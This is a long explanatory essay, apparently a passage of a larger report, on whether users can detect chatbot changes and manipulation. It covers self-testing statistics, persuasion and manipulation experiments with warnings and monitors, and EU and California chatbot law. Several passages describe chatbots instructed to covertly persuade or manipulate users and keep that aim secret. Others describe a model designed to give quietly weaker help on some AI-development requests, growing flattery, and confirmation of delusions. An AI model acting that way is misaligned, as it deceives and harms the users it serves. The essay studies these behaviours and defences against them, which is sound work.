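| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |

At a minute per question, detecting a 20-point drop takes about two hours. Almost no individual could detect a three-point drop, which is roughly what Anthropic found in one evaluation after instructing its chatbot to write less.

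The formula is for two rounds of unrelated questions. If both rounds use the same questions, the user can make the test somewhat more sensitive by looking only at the questions whose result changed. If ten went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 26. In the most favourable case, where every change is for the worse, about 37 questions are enough to detect the drop of 20 points.

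Such a test is much more informative than an impression. With 62 questions, it detects 80% of 20-point declines and wrongly reports a decline about 2.5% of the time when there was none. That gives a d′ of 2.8, compared with 0.51 for the users in the base-rate example. Suppose a suspicion has a 10% chance of being right, and any real decline is lasting and 20 points in size. The chance rises to 78% if the test also finds a decline and drops to about 2% if it doesn't. Someone who tests every week, whether or not they suspect a decline, will get a false alarm about once a year.

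*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs a public version of this test every day. It has about a hundred everyday tasks, such as reading a transit map or naming a bird in a picture, and a full run on 16 models costs around $50. Its questions are private so that companies can't train models on them. Over two weeks in August 2026, every model's score moved up and down, enough to change the rankings, but none showed a steady trend.

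Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the models may be improving and degrading after release, but ordinary variation between replies is a simpler explanation. The largest swings came from two DeepSeek models that took only the text tasks, so their scores were based on fewer questions and would vary more. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly on 27 July, two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. The timing is suggestive, but one small dip is weak evidence when scores fluctuate anyway.

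### What fixed questions miss

Testing in a new conversation won't reveal a fault that appears only in older ones. Anthropic's March 2026 bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a user who tested new sessions would have found nothing wrong. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in such stale sessions than in new ones, and says he had 11 of them open as he wrote.

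The test also misses gradual drift towards a user's opinions and the loss of accuracy as facts accumulate in a conversation. In Şenol's experiments, software that monitors a single conversation gave little reliable warning of that loss of accuracy. A user can come closer to detecting both problems by saving a long conversation, pasting it into a new one and asking the next question, both before and after the suspected change. But each long conversation gives only one answer to mark, and pasting it in would not reproduce a fault that depends on the session having been left idle.

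Some faults affect only certain users. During the 2025 routing fault, about 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before. An affected user who repeated the same questions in new conversations, or asked a friend to try them, could therefore have got good results if those conversations reached a healthy server.

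A test can also miss a change if it reaches the model by a different route than the user does. Anthropic's three changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model. GardenBench tests models through APIs, so it would have missed all three. For the same reason, users can best check a suspected change in the app where they noticed it.

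A change may also apply only to certain subjects, as with ChatGPT's safety routing of emotional messages. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had designed the model to give weaker help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a test made up of general questions would have had almost no chance of detecting it. The backlash began with a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page safety document, not with users who had noticed weaker answers. The company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

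Faults that occur at random are hard to catch even with the right questions. In an August 2026 forum post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged accidentally sending about 3% of some subscribers' messages to a smaller model. In a test of 62 questions, only about two would have gone to that model. Even if it got both wrong, the score would have dropped by about three points, well within normal variation.

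In such cases a user can do more by reporting the odd reply itself, with the time and the full conversation. After OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex, its engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

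## Choosing labels, warnings and monitors that help users

Few people will write 62 test questions before trusting a chatbot, so researchers have tried helping users with labels on the chat, warnings or lessons beforehand, and *monitors*, which are separate programs that check the chatbot's replies and alert the user to suspect ones. These aids differ in what users learn from them and when. Some affect what people notice, while others affect what they believe or choose.

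### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its aim

The simplest label states only that the user is talking to an AI, which European law now requires chatbot providers to make clear. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared such a label with a fuller one. In the study, 1,500 adults in the UK each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for a particular policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

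A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner repeating the message throughout it. The final third saw a strong form of intent disclosure. Their banner stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". Their card added the same message to the badge, named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one about secrecy.

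Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Nearly everyone who saw the AI label remembered it (97.8%), but they learned nothing from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Some of those without a label (29.5%) wrongly remembered seeing one.

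The intent disclosure gave people new information. Afterwards they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. They wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so they weren't cutting the conversation short. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. However, the card disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

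For the gardener, the equivalent would be a banner stating that the company had told the chatbot to recommend its raised-bed kit. This may be more useful than a "Sponsored" label beside the kit, because in the book experiment such labels made no clear difference to what people chose.

### Warnings and lessons beforehand

A warning can help even if it doesn't reveal the chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short paragraph before talking to a persuasive chatbot. It explained that language models can have motives other than accuracy, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political views by 48%.

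In the second experiment, some people also learned from their warning which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the specific one reduced it by 3.5.

The effect looks smaller in points than as a percentage. In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning reduced the change by only 1.8 points. But the percentage may understate the protection, because some of the change in the unwarned group was probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. The chatbot usually argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

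A longer lesson may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people, who either watched a video about the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Everyone then talked with a persuasive chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or featured certain hotels in its recommendations. The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the people who watched the video, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 4% to 65%.

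Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied biased AI writing suggestions and found that warnings failed (*Science Advances*, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on disputed subjects. While some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured one side, which they could accept by pressing tab.

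In the first experiment, on standardised testing in education, the suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The researchers measured awareness by asking participants about the suggestions and their own thinking. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

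In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their attitudes.

### Alerts during the conversation

A *just-in-time warning* appears at the same time as the suspect message. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate the user at ten fixed points. It might flatter the user, favour a brand, claim a human memory, introduce a topic nobody had raised or encourage something harmful. A second model checked every reply, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when that model detected one of these patterns.

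Thirty people received no help. The others were either briefed on the five patterns beforehand or shown the dog's alerts during the chat. Half of the briefed group also had to write an example of a manipulative message, and half of those with alerts had to type an answer to each one before continuing. All participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative.

| Help | Manipulative messages flagged (average) | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
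|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median participant in every group flagged nothing, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. But people with dismissible alerts followed the chatbot's steering much less often. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

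Only the dismissible alerts produced a statistically significant reduction, but each group had just 30 people, so the other kinds of help may also have worked. The two kinds of alert did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that requiring an answer is harmful. The two briefed groups combined followed the chatbot 12 points less often than people without help, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in 100. This comparison was not part of the planned analysis, but it agrees with Orchinik and Rand's larger experiments, so briefings probably help somewhat.

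DISARM, a monitor with more detailed disclosures, had a larger effect. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could open a tagged reply to see the phrase, the tactic's name, how it might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

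People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

### Where DISARM's annotations came from

In DISARM, the manipulative chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim before writing each reply. The interface took its annotations from that plan, so it did not have to detect the manipulation itself. Researchers call this an *oracle* design. It depends on a plan that a company hiding a sales target from its customers would not hand over.

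Smith and colleagues also tried the realistic alternative, a language model that labelled the tactics from the text alone. They measured its agreement with two researchers using kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Over 100 replies, the model scored between 0.01 and 0.11, while the two researchers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. DISARM as tested would therefore not work when the chatbot's aim is unknown. The 78% is an estimate of what disclosures could achieve if someone could produce them reliably.

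It is also unclear how much of the 78% depended on the detailed annotations. Comparing the results with one group that saw only the opening notice and another that saw tags on random replies would have helped to answer this. Orchinik and Rand's general warning removed about half of the shift in their experiments without any annotations, so the opening notice may account for much of the 78% too. In pilot interviews with 12 people, nobody rejected a tag outright, although the two researchers often disagreed about which tactics a reply contained, so users might accept wrong tags almost as readily as right ones.

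AI Watchdog's model did work from the text alone, and it caught about 87% of the scripted manipulation in the group with dismissible alerts. But its task was much easier, because it had to look for five patterns instead of 17 tactics, and the chatbot's instructions made some of those patterns blatant, such as describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single plain sentence.

### Why the results differ

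| Aid | What users learned | When | Effect on beliefs or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | They were talking to an AI | Before and throughout | None detected |
| Intent disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The chatbot's aim, method and instructions | Before and throughout | Shift in opinion about halved |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Chatbots can be instructed to persuade | Before | Shift in opinion about halved |
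| Warning about writing help (Dolan) | The assistant was biased | Before or after | None detected |
| Briefing (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Five patterns of manipulation | Before | About 12 points less compliance, not significant |
| Dismissible alert (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | This reply may be manipulative | At once | 18 points less compliance |
| Explained disclosures (Smith and colleagues) | The tactic and aim behind a reply | From the third reply | Shift in belief cut by 78% |

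Specific warnings are not always better than general ones. Telling Orchinik and Rand's participants which side the chatbot was on had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general warning. The general warning hinted at a motive, which the AI label did not. Once people know that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, they can probably tell from its arguments which side it favors. That would be harder with a chatbot that promotes a product by describing its rivals dully, so specific disclosure may matter more for sales than for politics.

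Timing alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Orchinik and Rand's advance warning worked, although Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need to see a warning alongside the biased suggestions for it to work. Conversations in Orchinik and Rand's study could be as short as three exchanges, whereas people in the AI Watchdog experiment read 28 replies. People may forget an advance warning over a long conversation, which would give alerts and permanent banners an advantage. Nobody has compared the same warning at different times in conversations of different lengths.

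A better explanation for the failure with writing help may be that people who write an essay with slanted suggestions are building the argument themselves. When people talk to a chatbot, they can argue back, as those who saw the intent disclosure reported doing. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or inferred their attitudes from it. The experiments were not designed to test these explanations.

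How much a warning or disclosure helps also depends on how strong the manipulation is. Most writers saw nothing wrong with the suggestions, so even those who were warned may have looked for bias, found none and relaxed. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, used only harmful aims and chose topics on which earlier participants' beliefs had shifted most, so there was more influence for the disclosures to remove. But disclosures add little when the manipulation is very crude. In the pilot interviews, the chatbot was often so blatant that people noticed the manipulation without help and had less reason to open the explanations. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

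Finally, choices and beliefs respond differently to help. A person who sees an alert can pick the other hotel without working out what they think of the first, but to change a belief back they have to decide which of the chatbot's points to keep. Beliefs are also easier to misreport, since people who have just been told that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand partly guarded against this in their housing experiment by including a real donation decision in their measure. The hotel choice was imaginary, so participants lost no money by choosing badly.

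### Noticing without resisting, and resisting without noticing

In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who had dismissible alerts followed the chatbot's steering 18 percentage points less often than people without help, but they didn't appear to notice more manipulation. They flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, about the same as people without help. Afterwards they rated the presence of manipulation at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for people without help.

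Flagging may be a poor measure of noticing in this group, because people have little reason to flag a message that a dog has just barked at. The ratings people gave afterwards don't have that problem, and those didn't rise either. With 30 people per group, the study could still have missed a moderate increase in awareness.

In the writing experiments, by contrast, warned participants knew about the bias but shifted as much as the others. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's full instructions still moved 6.3 points in the direction specified in those instructions. Some of that movement may have been reasonable, since a chatbot with a hidden aim can still give good evidence.

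In the Paris and presentation tasks, people flagged 14% of the chatbot's claims to have human memories or feelings, more than any other pattern, but accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4% of the flattery and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with it. Accepting a suggestion wasn't always a mistake, since a bakery recommended with a made-up memory could still be a good place for breakfast.

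The people who are good at noticing manipulation may also not be the ones who are good at resisting it. Participants who scored well on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more messages but followed the chatbot about as often as anyone else. Those who trusted AI more followed it somewhat more often and reported less manipulation. These correlations were weak (the strongest was 0.33), and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust only after the conversation, which could have influenced it.

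Even users who see a disclosure seldom confront the chatbot about it. Smith and colleagues sorted users' 1,927 messages from the conversations with DISARM. About 40% showed no resistance. Another 28% disputed the content of the advice, but fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Some users just redirected it, and one asked, "could you stop pushing the paid apps". People who offered no resistance tended to shift further towards the chatbot's aim, although they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

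A company therefore can't judge an aid by whether users remember it or report more manipulation. Nearly everyone remembered the AI label, but it didn't measurably protect them. The dismissible alerts would have looked useless if Poonsiriwong and colleagues had counted only how often users flagged manipulation.

### False alerts and habituation

The cartoon dog gave alerts too often. In the group with dismissible alerts, it gave about four per person on the 18 replies that had no scripted manipulation. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of these alerts were probably false. Treating them all as false gives a false alarm rate of 23%. Combined with the hit rate of 87%, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9, which is respectable.

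But manipulation was unusually common in these conversations. If one reply in 20 were manipulative, only 17% of the monitor's alerts would be correct. A monitor for daily use would need a much lower false alarm rate, even if it missed more manipulation as a result.

Users also get used to warnings, an effect called *habituation*. The dog barked at nearly half of all replies, and a user who heard it every day would probably start ignoring it. In pilot interviews for DISARM, people thought repeated warnings could be a burden, so Smith and colleagues kept one compulsory notice and made the explanations optional. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their intent disclosure could also become less effective as people get used to it. All of these experiments tested the aid in a single session, so none measured how quickly the protection would wear off.

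### Blanket distrust

A warning that makes people reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice. Orchinik and Rand checked for this by measuring trust in generative AI before and after the conversation. The warning lowered trust by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance, and the true drop is unlikely to be more than about 2.4 points. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups by the end, after everyone had learned of the manipulation. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more among those who had seen the disclosures.

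General trust in AI is only an indirect measure, because it can stay the same even when a warning banner leads a user to dismiss a true and useful fact. To detect this, researchers would have to show the same warning to people talking to an honest chatbot, which neither the political experiments nor the DISARM experiment did. They measured how much influence the aids blocked when there was influence to block, so they have no equivalent of a false alarm rate.

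Fan and colleagues' charity scenario came closest to testing whether trained participants could tell good requests from bad ones. Trained participants were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, including the one where the money would go to Save the Children. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 compared with $63 on average) and less to the chatbot that gave no cause ($43 compared with $61). This suggests that they distinguished somewhat between good and bad requests, but few people in each group paid, and the lower share of donors suggests that trained participants were also somewhat warier in general.

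### Privacy and honest declarations

A monitor has to read every message, including those about illness, money or a failing marriage. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Their prototype monitor sent conversations to the researchers' server, but it used a model that anyone can download, so a future version could run on the user's device. They also point out that a monitor could reveal which users are easiest to steer. A dishonest operator could sell or exploit that information.

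Intent disclosure avoids the privacy problem but depends on the honesty of the business that runs the chatbot. If that business declares a harmless aim and gives the chatbot a different one, users will have less protection than the label leads them to believe. Disclosure may also put honest businesses at a disadvantage. People who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that concealed its instructions would have avoided those reactions and been about twice as persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

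The general warning needs no access to the conversation and no cooperation from the deployer, so a school, employer or browser maker could provide it. But it can't help a user identify which reply to doubt.

### Matching the aid to the shift

These results support different aids for different problems. A business that has given its chatbot an aim can disclose it before the chat and keep the disclosure visible. When users can't rely on the business to do this, a general warning is the easiest protection to provide among those with good evidence. Alerts shown just before a user makes a choice are promising if false alerts are rare.

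There is much less evidence on chatbots that gradually become more agreeable. Flattery was one of AI Watchdog's five patterns, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report separately whether the alerts reduced its influence. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) treats detection as a yes-or-no judgement about a single reply, made from the text without access to the model. That could suit a browser monitor, but a gradual change may not be visible in any one reply. Noshin and colleagues list Anthropic's advice to users, which includes using neutral wording, starting new conversations and talking to someone they trust. The advice is sensible, but their study of forum posts did not test it.

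The case for notifying users of model swaps rests on an analogy with Fenn's telephone experiment, in which most of the warned listeners reported the change of voice and almost none of the unwarned ones did.

| Kind of shift | Aid with the best evidence | What it achieved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model takes over | A notice naming the model on each reply | Not tested in these experiments | Can't reveal an update that keeps the old name |
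| The chatbot agrees more and more | Putting the case from the other side in a new chat | Exposed a strongly sycophantic model in 63% of disputes, in simulations | No trial with users, and no tested warning for gradual drift |
| Political persuasion | Intent disclosure, or a general warning if the deployer discloses nothing | Each roughly halved the shift in opinion | Effect of repeated use, and of warnings about honest chatbots |
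| Steering towards a product or other choice | Dismissible alerts | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | Only 30 people per group, imaginary choices and many false alerts |
| Personal advice with a harmful hidden aim | Explained disclosures of tactics and aims | Shift in belief fell by 78% | Needs the chatbot's own plan |
| Slanted writing suggestions | None | Warnings before and after both failed | Alerts beside each suggestion remain untested in these experiments |
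| Answers become less accurate | Words of doubt that match the model's internal confidence | People told right answers from wrong ones better | Tested on older models and single answers, not on a decline during a conversation |

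## Deciding how much protection may depend on users

People who design or regulate chatbots have to plan for users who notice nothing. *User vigilance* means relying on users to spot a chatbot's harmful behaviour and correct for it. It costs companies little, and most chatbots already depend on it in several places.

| Existing safeguard | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|
| A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" | Working out which answers are wrong |
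| A notice that the user is talking to an AI | Working out what to distrust about it |
| A reminder to take a break | Stopping, and thinking again about the conversation |
| A thumbs-down button | Recognising a bad reply |
| A complaint channel | Noticing a problem and taking the trouble to describe it |

These safeguards can be weak even at their intended purpose. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a pop-up that OpenAI introduced to encourage breaks. Its two buttons read "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", so a user who wants to stop for any other reason has no button to press. The article reports on a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology that catalogued 37 manipulative design patterns in chatbots. According to the study, such patterns can influence even people who know they are talking to an AI.

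### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. Providers can leave it out if the fact would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant, but the Commission wants that exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

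The Commission expects the notice to help people adjust their trust in what they read. It may do so where people couldn't otherwise tell they were dealing with an AI, as with the undisclosed AI teammates in Yan and colleagues' experiment. In a chatbot app, it mostly repeats what users already know. Article 50 doesn't require a provider to announce that it has swapped the model or given it a hidden aim, although consumer and advertising law may cover some hidden promotion.

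Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

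Neither ban depends on whether the user noticed, but both set a high threshold for harm. Selling the gardener a raised-bed kit he didn't need would hardly count as significant harm, though talking a seriously ill person out of seeing a doctor might. It is less clear whether the first ban covers a chatbot that drifts into flattery as a side effect of its training, because perhaps nobody chose the technique on purpose.

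An amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, left both bans as they were. It added two more to Article 5, on sexual images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material. In Article 50 it rewrote only the paragraph on codes of practice. It also gave providers of systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it didn't delay the chatbot notice. The Act relies on users to be observant but doesn't require anyone to train them. Its duty to support AI literacy covers a company's staff and others who operate its systems, not its customers.

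### What California requires

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, systems that can keep up a social relationship with a user. Three of the laws, including California's, were already in effect in September 2026.

That law, published in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), relies heavily on notices. Operators must state that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also display a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. New York requires operators to remind all users, including adults, every three hours that the service is an AI, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. A break may give people time to reconsider,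 but neither reminder has to mention what the chatbot has said.

California has since moved much of the burden from children to companies with Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), the governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, said at the signing that we can't hand children technology built by some of the world's most sophisticated companies and then expect them to defend themselves against it.

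National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes new duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from praising a child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and understand the safety controls.

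These rules protect children even if they notice nothing, but they don't cover many situations in which a chatbot might steer someone. The definition excludes customer-service chatbots, which probably includes one that sells garden equipment. Adults benefit only if an operator applies the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages. It may also be hard to decide when praise becomes excessive. New York passed a similar ban on flattering minors in October, but *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law leaves this question open.

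### What a count of complaints can detect

One person's complaint is weak evidence, but a provider can pool the complaints of many. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and 10% of them complain in a normal month. That gives 1,000 complaints on average, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 30

Suppose also that 22% of the people affected by a harmful change complain. These rates are close to the shares of people in the e-book experiment who reported bias with the neutral chatbot and with the strongly persuasive one.

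| People affected by the change | Expected complaints | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,012 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1,060 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,120 | 4 |
| All 10,000 | 2,200 | 40 |

The change would be impossible to miss if it reached everyone, but if it reached 100 people it would add only 12 complaints, too few to distinguish from normal variation. A provider that investigates whenever complaints exceed 1,060 will have a false alarm about once every 44 months. A change must affect about 700 people to have an 80% chance of triggering an investigation.

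With a million users and the same rates, that number rises to about 7,100. A larger service can therefore detect a change that affects a smaller share of its users (0.7% instead of 7%), but ten times as many people are affected before it does.

This calculation assumes that each user decides independently whether to complain. But people read each other's complaints, and one news story can prompt thousands more. Their standards also rise over time, as the Arena votes on unchanged models suggest. If these effects make the normal complaint rate vary from month to month with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of complaints rises from 30 to about 104. A change then has to affect about a quarter of all users before the provider has an 80% chance of catching it. Having more users no longer helps much, because the same news influences all of them.

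Providers can avoid much of this problem by giving an update to a random half of users first. Both halves see the same headlines and have the same rising standards, so a difference between their complaint rates probably comes from the update. This works only if users don't know which version they have. It also doesn't help with hardware faults or with changes that affect very few people.

For rare faults, reading the complaints is more useful than counting them, because almost nobody reports something like Thai characters in an English answer by mistake. It can even help that users influence each other's reports, because once one person finds a fault, others know what to look for. This happened in September 2025, when a user found signs of ChatGPT's hidden switch between models.

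Pooled reports can therefore catch a sudden, unpleasant change that reaches many people, or a rare change with an obvious symptom. They are poor at catching a hidden aim that affects a few hundred customers, or a decline so slow that the added complaints come to seem normal. If users enjoy the change, complaints may fall.

### When users approve of the harm

People sometimes give high ratings to conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that Claude would leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a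 user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had already acted on the chatbot's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values.

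That last result doesn't show that people are good at noticing this kind of harm. The software often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so it was bound to find many unhappy users. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

The ratings have other limits. Only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A person might give a thumbs-up for useful help in a conversation that was risky in another way. But if users had generally noticed and disliked these risks, they should have rated the conversations lower, not higher.

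A provider that watches its thumbs-up rate could mistake growing flattery for an improvement. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering replies and 50% of candid ones. If the share of flattering replies grows from 10% to 50%, the approval rate rises from 51% to 55%. Training on those ratings would then make the problem worse by favouring more flattery, as probably happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

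Companies often build a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer, and train the chatbot to score well with it rather than training directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. The share of risky replies among those kept changed little when there were more replies to choose from.

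So this preference model didn't amplify the problem, as raw ratings might have, but it didn't correct it either. The prompts were artificial, and the software that judged the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. Even so, a company can't assume that its usual training will remove a harm that users like, so it needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from users' approval.

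### Who is least able to notice

The laws for children are based on the assumption that children are worse than adults at protecting themselves from a chatbot. This is a reasonable precaution, but the experiments on noticing changes in a chatbot tested mostly adults, so they can't show how much worse children are. A child has less knowledge to check an answer against and less experience of being sold things, but a teenager who uses a chatbot every day might notice a change of tone before a parent would.

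There is better evidence about people in distress, though it concerns risk more than noticing. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once, in about one conversation in 300. Both the potential for disempowerment and signs that it had occurred were generally more common when users were more vulnerable. The researchers could not tell whether these users noticed less. The users may instead have asked for more of the advice that carries these risks.

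Isolated users probably find it harder to notice changes in a chatbot's behavior. People often learn from someone else that a person has lied to them, and Allan Brooks escaped his three-week delusion by consulting a second chatbot. About a quarter of the groups of conversations in which users relied heavily on Claude described people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. Such users have fewer chances to hear a second opinion, and some rejected other sources of help as inadequate.

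Users' knowledge of the subject may matter more than their experience with chatbots. Experience with chatbots didn't predict which students in Bo and colleagues' study noticed the sycophancy, and the evidence that familiarity with AI helps people notice a different model is weak. The benefit of knowing the subject is more obvious, since an experienced gardener can reject an April date for tomatoes without any special skill with chatbots. But people tend to ask for advice on the subjects they know least about.

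A safeguard that works for the average user can fail the people who need it most. The AI Act's exception for obvious cases has this weakness because it refers to an average, observant person. Product tests have it too if they report only an average detection rate. Designers should recruit children, beginners and isolated people for these tests where ethically possible, and report the results for each group separately.

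### The case for relying on users

Users have a better record of finding faults than their detection rates suggest. They reported the faults in Claude in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026 while Anthropic's own tests were missing them. They also use chatbots in far more ways than any laboratory would think to test. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Users complained most about unreliable answers, but their secondary worries differed by product; with Gemini, for example, they worried about privacy. Li and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies and users emphasise different risks. Forum posts can't show which worries were justified, but a provider that ignored them would know less about its product.

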